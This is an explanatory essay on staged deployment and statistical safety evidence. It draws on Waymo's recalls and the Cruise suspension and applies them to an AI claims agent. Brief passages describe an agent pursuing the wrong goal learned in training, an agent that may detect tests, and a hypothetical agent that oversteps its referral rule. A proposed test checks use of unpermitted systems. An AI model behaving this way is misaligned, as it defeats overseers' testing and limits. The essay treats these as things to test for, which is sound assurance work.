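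*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests behind these decisions. Testers put the software in an urgent situation caused by another road user doing something surprising, then measure whether it avoids the collision or makes it less severe. Waymo used this and other methods before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Those rides didn't include freeways at the time.

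These tests address a major cause of crashes, but they all involve someone else behaving unexpectedly. They don't test what the car does when the road itself is the hazard, as it was in San Antonio.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026, in an area of about 60 square miles, roughly an eighth of the city. During heavy rain on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on, according to the recall notice described in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The flood then washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

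Ten days later Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles, covering both generations of its driving system. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* also reported the company's claim, based on 170 million driverless miles, that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

The accident is compatible with that claim. The miles had tested how the cars behave around pedestrians, parked vehicles and other drivers, which they meet constantly, but were much weaker evidence about deep water on fast roads. The number of relevant encounters matters more than the total distance, as some invented rates show. Suppose that in Waymo's older cities a car met a flooded fast road once in every 50 million miles. The whole record would then contain three or four cases. If the rate in a city with frequent flash floods was once in every 500,000 miles,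 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would meet one about every 100 days.

Unfamiliar conditions only partly explain what happened, because the car did detect the water. SFist reports that the software was designed to slow down at potentially flooded roads but not necessarily to stop. It suggests that this was an overcorrection, since earlier versions had stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, Waymo had reduced needless stops but made it more likely that a car would drive into deep water. Slowing down is reasonable where standing water is nearly always shallow, but it can be disastrous where a dip in the road fills with deep, fast-moving water.

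An AI insurance agent could fail in the same way. Paying a doubtful refund often makes sense, because the sum is small and arguing would annoy the customer. An agent that kept this habit when it moved to medical claims could lose a lot of money, even if it read every document correctly.

The small first stage did help, because it limited how many cars were exposed to the local weather and within three months revealed a fault that affected the entire fleet. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

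But the stage limited the area and still let the cars use fast roads in heavy rain. The early California permits had banned driving in heavy rain, and a similar restriction in San Antonio might have kept the car out of the creek. Waymo had also had a warning earlier in April, when another empty car became stranded in floodwater. Aviation regulators use harmless failures like that one to prevent worse ones. Whatever Waymo did in response to the warning didn't prevent the creek accident.

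A small area also limits the number of accidents, but not how bad each one can be. The same mistake could have killed someone if a passenger had been inside. The insurance firm's €200 payment cap is a better safeguard in this respect because it limits the loss from each payment.

Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can mark an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This protection doesn't depend on the driving system's own decisions, but it only helps if an official knows about the flood before a car reaches it.

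### Recalls and failed fixes

A car maker that finds a safety defect must issue a recall, which means reporting the defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and providing a remedy. Waymo can usually provide the remedy by updating its software, so most cars stay in service. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls related to how its cars assess the road.

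| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update already released in November |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | Tighter weather limits, with a full fix to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | No freeway driving until a fix was ready |
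| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix was ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update completed on 6 November |

Waymo's June recall followed 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo started driving on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

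The fix didn't work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

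The DMV banned driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the DMV wants evidence about construction zones and emergency vehicles in particular. This is a better condition than a general mileage requirement, because a million trouble-free miles on open freeways would be weak evidence that the cars can handle closed ones safely.

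The DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets. Its new rules let the agency reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a driver in the car, without suspending the whole permit. This makes it easier to act early, since the regulator doesn't have to choose between shutting down a service and doing nothing.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although California's order didn't apply there. The permits were local, but the cars share a driving system, so they all had the same fault. A regulator in one state can therefore find a problem that matters in every state where the cars operate, and it would be reckless to wait for each state to find it separately.

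The school bus recall had a similar history. Austin's school district had listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo announced the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

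Failed fixes are a particular risk with learned systems. A mechanic who replaces a cracked fuel pipe can see that the new one is intact, but a retrained driving model may pass tests on hundreds of closed lanes and still fail at the next one because the cones, signs or lighting are different. The insurance firm should therefore be careful about restoring authority after a retrained agent passes a test on the claims it previously got wrong. The firm should also test the agent on new claims that could trigger the same error, and restart it with a lower payment limit.

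Robotaxis also tend to fail together. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, whereas three human drivers might have made different decisions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos reached junctions without working traffic lights and asked remote staff to confirm what to do. SFist reports that Waymo blamed the resulting traffic jams on the number of simultaneous requests, which overwhelmed the staff. A trial with a few cars could have missed this problem even if every request worked. The insurance firm's adjusters would face the same problem if an airline collapsed.

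### The Cruise suspension

A gate also depends on the regulator receiving accurate information. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

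The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had shown officials video of the impact and the first stop but not of the car dragging the woman, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had played the full video in some meetings, possibly over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm found no proof that they had meant to deceive officials. In 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

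The missing information mattered because it concerned a separate decision the car made after the collision. The first impact might have been hard for any driver to avoid, but pulling over with a person underneath was a failure of the system. A regulator who knew only about the impact could reasonably have blamed the human driver and left the permits in place.

California's current rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. They also require each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This data would help explain the collision, but the rules don't expressly require data from the seconds afterwards, when the Cruise car made its worst decision. An insurer could make a similar mistake by keeping the agent's reasons for refusing a claim but not its replies to the customer's complaint.

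### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo claims that, over the same distance, its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These are Waymo's own figures, and the latest that Potter reports.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but some of the evidence comes from work with outsiders. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. They found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, though Waymo staff worked on this study too.

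The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of data that companies must report to the federal government, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road. This analysis is more independent, but while a falling rate shows that Waymo is improving, it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

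A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads, because people drive on rural roads, in snow and in places that Waymo avoids. The company also has far less experience on freeways than on city streets. A good average can hide a specific fault. A fleet that rarely meets construction zones could cut pedestrian injuries by 90% and still drive into every zone it meets. The DMV therefore had good reason to ban freeway driving without waiting for the overall crash rate to rise.

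The comparisons make it plausible that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where most of the evidence comes from, but they don't justify assuming the same for a new type of road or a city with different weather.

### The cost of waiting

Strict gates can also lead to deaths, because people keep driving while safer cars wait for approval. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing automated cars into general use when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

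The comparison covered 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how fast the technology improved. Over several decades, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some of the futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers replace a tenth of all driving, they prevent about 400 deaths a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). The benefit grows as more people use the cars and the software improves. Earlier release can speed up that improvement because developers learn from more driving.

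This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer, which is very hard to establish for deaths with a small fleet. It also assumes that the software keeps improving after release. Waymo's failed fixes show that particular faults can persist for months, though its falling crash rate suggests that its software is improving overall.

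The model also depends on the assumption that early failures don't turn people against the technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing cars three years early saves 400 lives a year, or 1,200 in total. A scandal then delays, by two years, a better generation that is 80% safer and would have done a fifth of all driving. That generation would have prevented 12,800 deaths during the delay (40,000 deaths a year × 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 years), so the early release has done more harm than good. A small enough backlash would reverse the result.

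Cruise provides some evidence for this concern. It stopped its driverless service across the country after the suspension, and General Motors ended funding for its robotaxi business in December 2024. But Waymo kept its permits and expanded into many more cities. The backlash badly damaged Cruise but did not stop the industry, perhaps because much of the anger was about how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

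Kalra and Groves compared dates for general release, but a staged scheme can let some cars onto the road long before then. Small stages let developers learn from real driving while limiting the number of people at risk. They still delay some of the benefit, so a regulator should ask what each extra month of waiting is likely to reveal. For example, another month of dry weather in San Antonio would have revealed very little about floods.

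The harm from waiting also depends on who does the work in the meantime. If a city delays robotaxis, people drive instead, and Waymo's record suggests that they crash more often than its cars do on ordinary city streets. This gives regulators a reason to allow robotaxis there before every doubt is settled. The case is weaker for freeways with construction crews, where Waymo has less of a record and its cars have repeatedly made the same mistake.

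## How much a clean record proves

Just as robotaxi companies count miles without a serious crash, the insurance firm can count claims without a harmful failure. Suppose its agent has decided 1,000 baggage claims and nobody has found a harmful failure among them. The head of claims wants to know how often the agent might still fail and how many more claims she can safely give it. She can calculate both, but the calculations rest on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

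### The basic bound

If every claim has the same probability p of a harmful failure, and the outcome of one claim doesn't affect the others, the chance of getting through n claims without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in 1,000 claims on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 claims without a failure, so the firm's record would be unsurprising even for an agent that bad. The chance falls to 14% for 2,000 claims and 5% for 3,000.

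Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n clean cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean claims | Failure rate is below | Time needed at 50 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 days |
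| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 600 days |

The 95% here means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A record with one failure can still be useful. With one failure among n claims, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the firm could support a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 4,700 claims. But it should choose the number of claims in advance, for the same reason that drug companies plan their interim analyses before a trial starts.

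Clean records matter mainly for failures so serious that the firm hopes to see none. An agent that gets 1% of baggage claims slightly wrong will almost certainly make a mistake within the first 1,000, and the firm can estimate the rate by counting the mistakes. But if the firm would tolerate wrongly refusing to pay a hospital bill only once in 100,000 claims, it needs 300,000 clean claims, which would take more than 16 years at 50 a day.

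Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the same cars would need about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

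### What prior confidence adds

Unlike the 3/n rule, Bayesian methods take into account what the firm knew about the agent before it started work. The assessor starts with a probability that the agent is good enough and updates it as the record grows. But she has to choose that starting probability, and she may not be able to justify it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger by asking the assessor for very little. She might say only that she is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. For the other 10%, the method assumes the worst case, that the cars are slightly more dangerous than the required limit. This is the worst case because such cars can go a long way without a death, whereas very dangerous cars would soon cause one.

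If the assessor starts with that 90% confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough to make her 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If she starts with only 10% confidence, she needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million under the simple rule.

The gap comes from the difference in starting odds. To raise a probability from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1), the record only has to slightly more than double the odds. To reach 95% from 10% (odds of 1 to 9), it has to multiply them by 171.

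The same method would help the insurance firm. If the head of claims were already 90% confident that the agent causes harm no more than once in 100,000 claims, she would need about 755 clean claims, rather than 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. But she would need a good reason for that confidence, since the lower number depends entirely on it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that in cars such confidence could come from a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. Strigini (2021) notes that a simple safety monitor may be "perfect", meaning that it never systematically misses a danger, but that this becomes less likely as the environment gets more complex. The firm's payment service, which rejects anything over €200, is that kind of simple system, unlike the agent's reading of doctors' letters.

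### Confidence in the next period only

Proving that a system is safe for its whole life may be impossible, but at each gate the head of claims only has to decide whether the agent should handle the next batch. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, build a method on this idea. In their method, called confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, the added confidence justifies more operation.

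Let θ be the probability, before the agent starts, that it never causes a harmful failure of the kind in question. If it isn't perfect in this sense, it fails on each case with some unknown probability q. After n clean cases, the probability that the next m cases will also be clean is at least the lowest value that this expression can take for any q:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

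The denominator is the probability of the record the firm has seen, which is n cases without a failure. This could happen because the agent never fails, or because it sometimes fails but didn't in those n cases. The numerator is the probability of no failures in all n + m cases.

With θ = 0.9, 1,000 clean cases completed and 1,000 to come, the worst value of q is about 0.00072, or one failure in 1,400 cases. A faulty agent with that rate has a 48.7% chance of a clean first 1,000 and a 23.7% chance of a clean 2,000. The expression becomes (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487), or 97.4%. This rate is the worst because a higher one would probably have shown up in the first 1,000 cases, and a lower one would probably do no harm in the next 1,000.

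The table gives the guaranteed probability of no failure after 1,000 clean cases, for three starting beliefs.

| Prior belief that the agent never fails | Next 1,000 cases | Next 5,000 cases | Next 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The 94% for 5,000 cases agrees with the figure that Bishop and colleagues give for a period five times as long as the record.

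In the top row, the probability never falls below 90%, however far ahead the firm looks, because the firm assumed that 90% at the start. Bishop and colleagues make the same point using the level of belief an assessor must start with. To be 95% confident in a clean period as long as the record, she must start at 82%. For a period 100 times as long, she must start at 95%, so the record has added almost nothing to her confidence.

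The bottom row is the more realistic one for an agent that reads medical letters, though even 10% may be too generous. Bishop and colleagues say that perfection isn't generally plausible for complex systems that depend on machine learning. They suggest replacing "never fails" with "fails so rarely that it makes no difference over the period in question". For a car, this might be one accident in 100 million kilometres, which adds a risk of only 1% over the first million. Similarly, a claims agent that failed once in a million claims would add a risk of at most about 1% over the next 10,000. This substitution makes the mathematics usable, but the firm still has to justify believing that the failure rate is so low.

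### How fast to expand

The result of this formula depends only on the ratio of future cases to past ones. With a 90% prior, the next batch can be three times as large as the whole record while the chance of a clean batch stays at about 95%. After 1,000 clean claims, the firm could therefore process another 3,000, then 12,000, then 48,000. If the next batch after the first 1,000 were 10,000 claims, the worst-case risk of a failure would be 7.3%, compared with 2.6% for another 1,000.

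The firm should therefore measure a stage in cases rather than weeks. If it lets the agent handle another 3,000 claims after 1,000 clean ones, that permission lasts 60 days at 50 claims a day. If the firm starts selling insurance through a large airline and receives 500 claims a day, the permission runs out in six days.

Bishop and colleagues work through the same problem with vehicles for a closed site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports 95% confidence in five times as much further operation. Five vehicles would take ten years to do that much, but if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet does it in about ten months. Slowing growth to three vehicles a month during the first year extends this to 15.4 months.

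*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, an earlier paper by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), applies this reasoning to aircraft. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights of evidence, whereas the aircraft of one type may make more than 100 million flights. The paper suggests that a regulator initially needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those flights go well, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. The paper presents this as a possible explanation of why certification works and proposes experiments to test it, but reports no results from them.

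The formula allows very fast growth, perhaps too fast. If each of the firm's stages lasted 20 days, the daily number of claims could rise from 50 to 2,400 by the fourth stage. But appeals can take months to arrive, so a 20-day-old claim can't yet be counted as clean. If appeals usually arrive within three months, the firm should count only claims that are at least three months old. This delay would slow the expansion much more than the formula does.

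A failure ends the process because it shows that the agent can fail, so θ drops to zero and the guarantee disappears. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one accident would be a serious warning. A system in wide use will eventually have some failures even if it is acceptably safe, and the firm then needs a method that estimates the failure rate.

The log also needs to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They calculated how many clean decisions would restore confidence after one failure. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 1,000 times as many clean decisions as one who knew only that the monitor had failed. With weaker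 prior evidence, no clean run was long enough. If the log doesn't distinguish wrong payments from wrong refusals, the firm could therefore restore the agent's authority much too early.

### Moving evidence to a new domain

The discussion so far applies when the kind of work stays the same. The firm also wants to know whether its record on one kind of claim counts towards another, which is a question of evidence transfer. Companies often count all the old evidence or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for an approach in between.

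Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city during winter and will now drive there in summer. The car and roads stay the same, but the share of difficult scenarios, such as rain in poor light, falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that the failure rate in summer will be no higher than in winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. She wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 during summer.

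The researchers calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The 120 is a rough figure. The paper leaves out the proof, and it reports 84.4% confidence for 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter record, whereas its stated inputs give 82.7%. The example also uses assumed numbers rather than a real car's record.

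An exchange rate of about eight old cases to one new case is still a useful reminder that a good record doesn't simply carry over. At 50 baggage claims a day, the firm could collect 120 new cases in less than two and a half days, which would be easier than arguing about the old ones. Evidence from the old setting matters more when new cases are rare. If only 2.5 medical claims arrive each day, collecting 120 takes about seven weeks.

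A small doubt about the new setting can greatly increase the testing required. Zhao and colleagues consider cars that have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough to meet the target there, and then move to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further test miles. If she is 99% confident, they need about 19 million. If she is 80% confident, they need about 170 million, which is more than they needed in the first city.

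In the last result, the extra information seems, oddly, to have made matters worse. This happens because the assessor was separately 90% confident that the cars were very safe in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that they are probably no less safe in the second. If she can directly justify a strong belief about the second city, she may do better to assess it from scratch.

Conditions get easier from winter to summer, but the insurance firm plans to move to harder work by leaving medical claims until last. A sensible head of claims would not be 90% confident that the agent fails no more often on medical claims than on refunds. Suppose she is 90% confident that the agent is excellent at refunds but at most 10% confident that it is no worse at medical claims. Under the method of Zhao and colleagues, the guaranteed confidence for medical claims is then zero, whatever the refund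 record.

Staged expansion tends to move from simple cases to harder ones, the direction in which a clean record is weakest as evidence. The refund record can still show that the agent connects to the payment system properly and keeps to its limits, since those parts of the job are the same. A record on medical claims could support a later move to simple baggage claims, but few firms would choose that order.

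### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, thinks that bootstrapping exposes the public to too much risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk abstract, he rejects arguments that a run of testing without accidents makes further testing safe enough, and arguments that a system is "probably perfect", the kind of belief that θ represents. He also objects to releasing updates in phases on the same reasoning. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he says more bluntly that testing without a driver to show safety is itself unsafe.

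The arithmetic supports part of this complaint. The firm gets its clean record only after 1,000 customers have taken the risk. Up to one in ten such programmes could include a harmful failure at that stage with a 90% prior, and up to nine in ten with an honest prior of 10%.

A clean result isn't conclusive, because an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 claims has a 90% chance of handling its first 1,000 without a failure.

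Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of the amount of testing. An earlier paper, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020), helps explain what this could involve. Koopman and Wagner accept that developers may have to deploy a car before they are certain how safe it is. Developers should first show that the car's expected safety is acceptable, then use feedback from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly.

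The insurance firm's safety case might include the claim that the agent sends any document it can't read to an adjuster. Suppose the agent instead guesses at a blurred hospital bill and gets it right. Nobody is harmed, so the record stays clean, but part of the safety case has turned out to be false. The firm should stop and investigate, even though a simple count of failures would support expanding the agent's use.

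Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method requires a justified prior belief before the first case, so it doesn't recommend starting without good evidence. They can also reply that companies already expand on the strength of clean records, and a conservative formula at least stops companies from claiming more confidence than the record supports. The formula also lets a regulator limit the risk by limiting growth. Bishop and colleagues restrict their claims to the early use of complex vehicles and to simple vehicles in controlled places, and they present their work as compatible with Koopman's approach of updating a safety case.

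The two sides are closer than the objection suggests, because θ has to come from something like a safety case, but they disagree about how far to trust θ. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed the same checks would ever fail, or looking at how many such systems have failed. Aviation has a history that could help answer this, but nobody has followed 100 claims agents for long enough to know, so Koopman's argument is stronger for an agent's judgement. The bootstrapping argument is much more convincing for the payment limit, which is simple and separately tested.

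Bishop and colleagues note that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a software safety argument to include both evidence that the developers did excellent work and independent checks, including statistical tests. An insurer could reasonably adopt the same rule and refuse to let a long clean record make up for a poor safety case.

### Are the cases independent?

The calculations treat each claim as an independent test, but claims arrive in clusters. A strike at one airport can produce 300 nearly identical claims for delayed baggage, and an agent that gets the first one right will probably get the rest right too. In the extreme case, all the claims on a given day succeed or fail together. The firm's 3,000 clean claims then amount to only 60 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 3/60, or 5%, instead of 0.1%.

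Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest justifiable confidence that a monitor fails in fewer than 1 in 100 decisions. When they assumed independence, confidence kept rising as the clean run got longer. When they allowed for even slight doubt about independence, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run can mean that the software is good or that conditions have stayed easy.

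Running many copies of one model makes this problem worse, because the copies share the same faults and may all meet the same trigger at once. But they also share the same failure rate, so the firm can add their cases together, which it couldn't do with 200 adjusters of varying ability.

Suppose 200 copies each decide 50 claims a day, and on one day in 1,000 a faulty exchange-rate feed makes every copy pay the wrong amount. The firm has a 94% chance of seeing no such day in its first 60. It would then have 600,000 clean claims, and the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 200,000. The true long-run rate is 1 in 1,000, and each failure affects 10,000 customers in a day. The firm should therefore count separate days, seasons and events as well as claims, and limit the total that all copies can pay out.

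### Does the agent stay the same?

A clean record describes the version that produced it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warned that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates previous experience. If the vendor updates the firm's model every week and the firm restarts its count each time, the count never exceeds 350 claims, and the best bound the firm can reach is 3/350, or about 1 in 120. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would have to keep the same version for 60 days.

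Discarding the whole record after every minor update would often be too strict. Zhao and colleagues treat a new version the same way as a new city. Take the firm that needed 755 clean claims because it had strong prior confidence in its agent. It needs about 200 more if it is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and about 1,900 more if it is 80% confident.

It would be hard to justify 99% for a learned system, because retraining can change abilities that the vendor didn't mean to touch. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine learning systems can't be assumed to reduce the failure rate, which may just go up and down. Several of Waymo's fixes were disappointing in the same way. Tests on verified past claims would give the firm some confidence, but a substantially updated version still needs its own record.

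### Does the mix of cases stay the same?

The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate across the mix of cases the agent has seen. If 5% of the firm's 3,000 clean claims, or 150, were medical, the bound for medical claims alone is 3/150, or 2%. The agent could fail on one medical claim in 50 and never on baggage, and its overall failure rate would still be 1 in 1,000. If medical claims then became a larger share of the total, the overall rate would exceed the bound the firm thought it had established.

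Waymo's flood recall showed that a long record can contain very few of the cases that matter. Bishop and colleagues also caution against using a summer's operation to predict the winter. The firm should keep a separate count for each type of claim that could cause serious harm, though some counts will stay too small to prove much. At 2.5 medical claims a day, it would need more than three years to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for those claims alone.

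The mix of cases may also change because fraudsters adapt once the agent gains authority. Even a large number of clean drafts cannot show how the agent will handle those fraudsters.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car needs to meet several criteria, including a good overall safety record and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A claims agent could have fewer failures overall than adjusters, but most of its failures could be on claims from elderly travellers with long medical histories.

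### Does the firm see every failure?

A case counts as clean if nobody noticed a failure, even if one occurred. If the firm detects only a fraction d of harmful failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). With 3,000 apparently clean claims, the agent's failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200 if the firm detects 20% of harmful failures, or 1 in 50 if it detects only 5%.

The firm usually doesn't know its detection rate, which makes the bound hard to use. It can avoid the problem by choosing 300 claims at random and having experienced adjusters decide each one again without seeing the agent's answer. If they find no harmful failures and their own checks are reliable, the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Those 300 claims are better evidence than 3,000 that nobody checked properly. At 50 claims a day, the agent decides 300 in a week.

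## What tests in unfamiliar environments show

An agent's clean record covers only the cases it happened to receive. At 2.5 medical claims a day, the firm could wait months for one with a hospital bill in two currencies and a patient who has changed her surname. In a test, the firm can write 50 such claims and run the agent on them in an afternoon, with no traveller depending on the result. But someone has to think of the cases, and the agent may be able to tell that they aren't real.

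A test can measure at least four things about the claims agent.

| What the test measures | How the firm could measure it |
|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar work | Give the agent claims, policy wordings and tools it has never met, and count the correct decisions. |
| Consistency | Give it the same claim several times and see whether its decision changes. |
| Staying within scope | Put systems it has no permission to use within its reach in a simulation, and see whether it uses them. |
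| Stopping or asking | Remove a document, or make two documents contradict each other, and see whether it refers the claim to an adjuster. |

Hsu and colleagues want firms to report such measures separately and to set the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. If the measures were combined into one score, an agent that reads receipts well could score highly despite ignoring its limits.

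### Work the agent hasn't met before

A learned system can do well in training for the wrong reason. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end. It could still jump and dodge as well as before, but it had learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin. The researchers could not have detected this from its training score.

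Language-model agents have much broader training, and newer results are less stark. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained agents in one environment at a time, such as a simulated online shop, and then tested them in others. Most agents also improved in the other environments, but by less than in the one they trained in, and some got worse. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues made controlled changes to users' requests, the available tools, the tools' outputs and the domain. The trained agents' performance fell by varying amounts.

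It is hard to guess which skills will carry over. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that realism and similar wording were not the main factors in how well skills transferred. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents better for simulated science tasks than practice in a more realistic household environment did. So the resemblance between refunds and insurance claims is a poor reason to skip the test.

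Even an agent that succeeds in the new environment may not understand it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in 30 environments and quizzed them on those environments, using 1,967 questions. Success at the tasks was often a poor guide to how well an agent understood its surroundings. A claims agent might similarly decide every test claim correctly without knowing which of two folders holds the current policy wording, then make a mistake the first time the folders differ.

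### Why an average hides inconsistency

Suppose two agents each decide 90% of the test claims correctly. One, the erratic agent, has a 10% chance of getting each claim wrong. The other, the predictable agent, gets a claim wrong whenever it has a handwritten receipt, as 10% of the test claims do, and gets every other claim right.

The firm can tell the erratic agent from the predictable one by running every claim eight times. If the runs are independent, the erratic agent gets all eight right for 43% of the claims, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43, while the predictable agent does so for 90%. The firm could send handwritten receipts to an adjuster and let the predictable agent handle the rest, but a similar fix wouldn't work for the erratic agent.

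The same calculation applies within a single claim. If a medical claim takes eight steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and any mistake spoils the result, the agent gets the whole claim right 43% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In τ-bench, the agent handles refunds, bookings and cancellations for an airline's customers, which is close to the firm's own business. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. Each model attempted every task five times.

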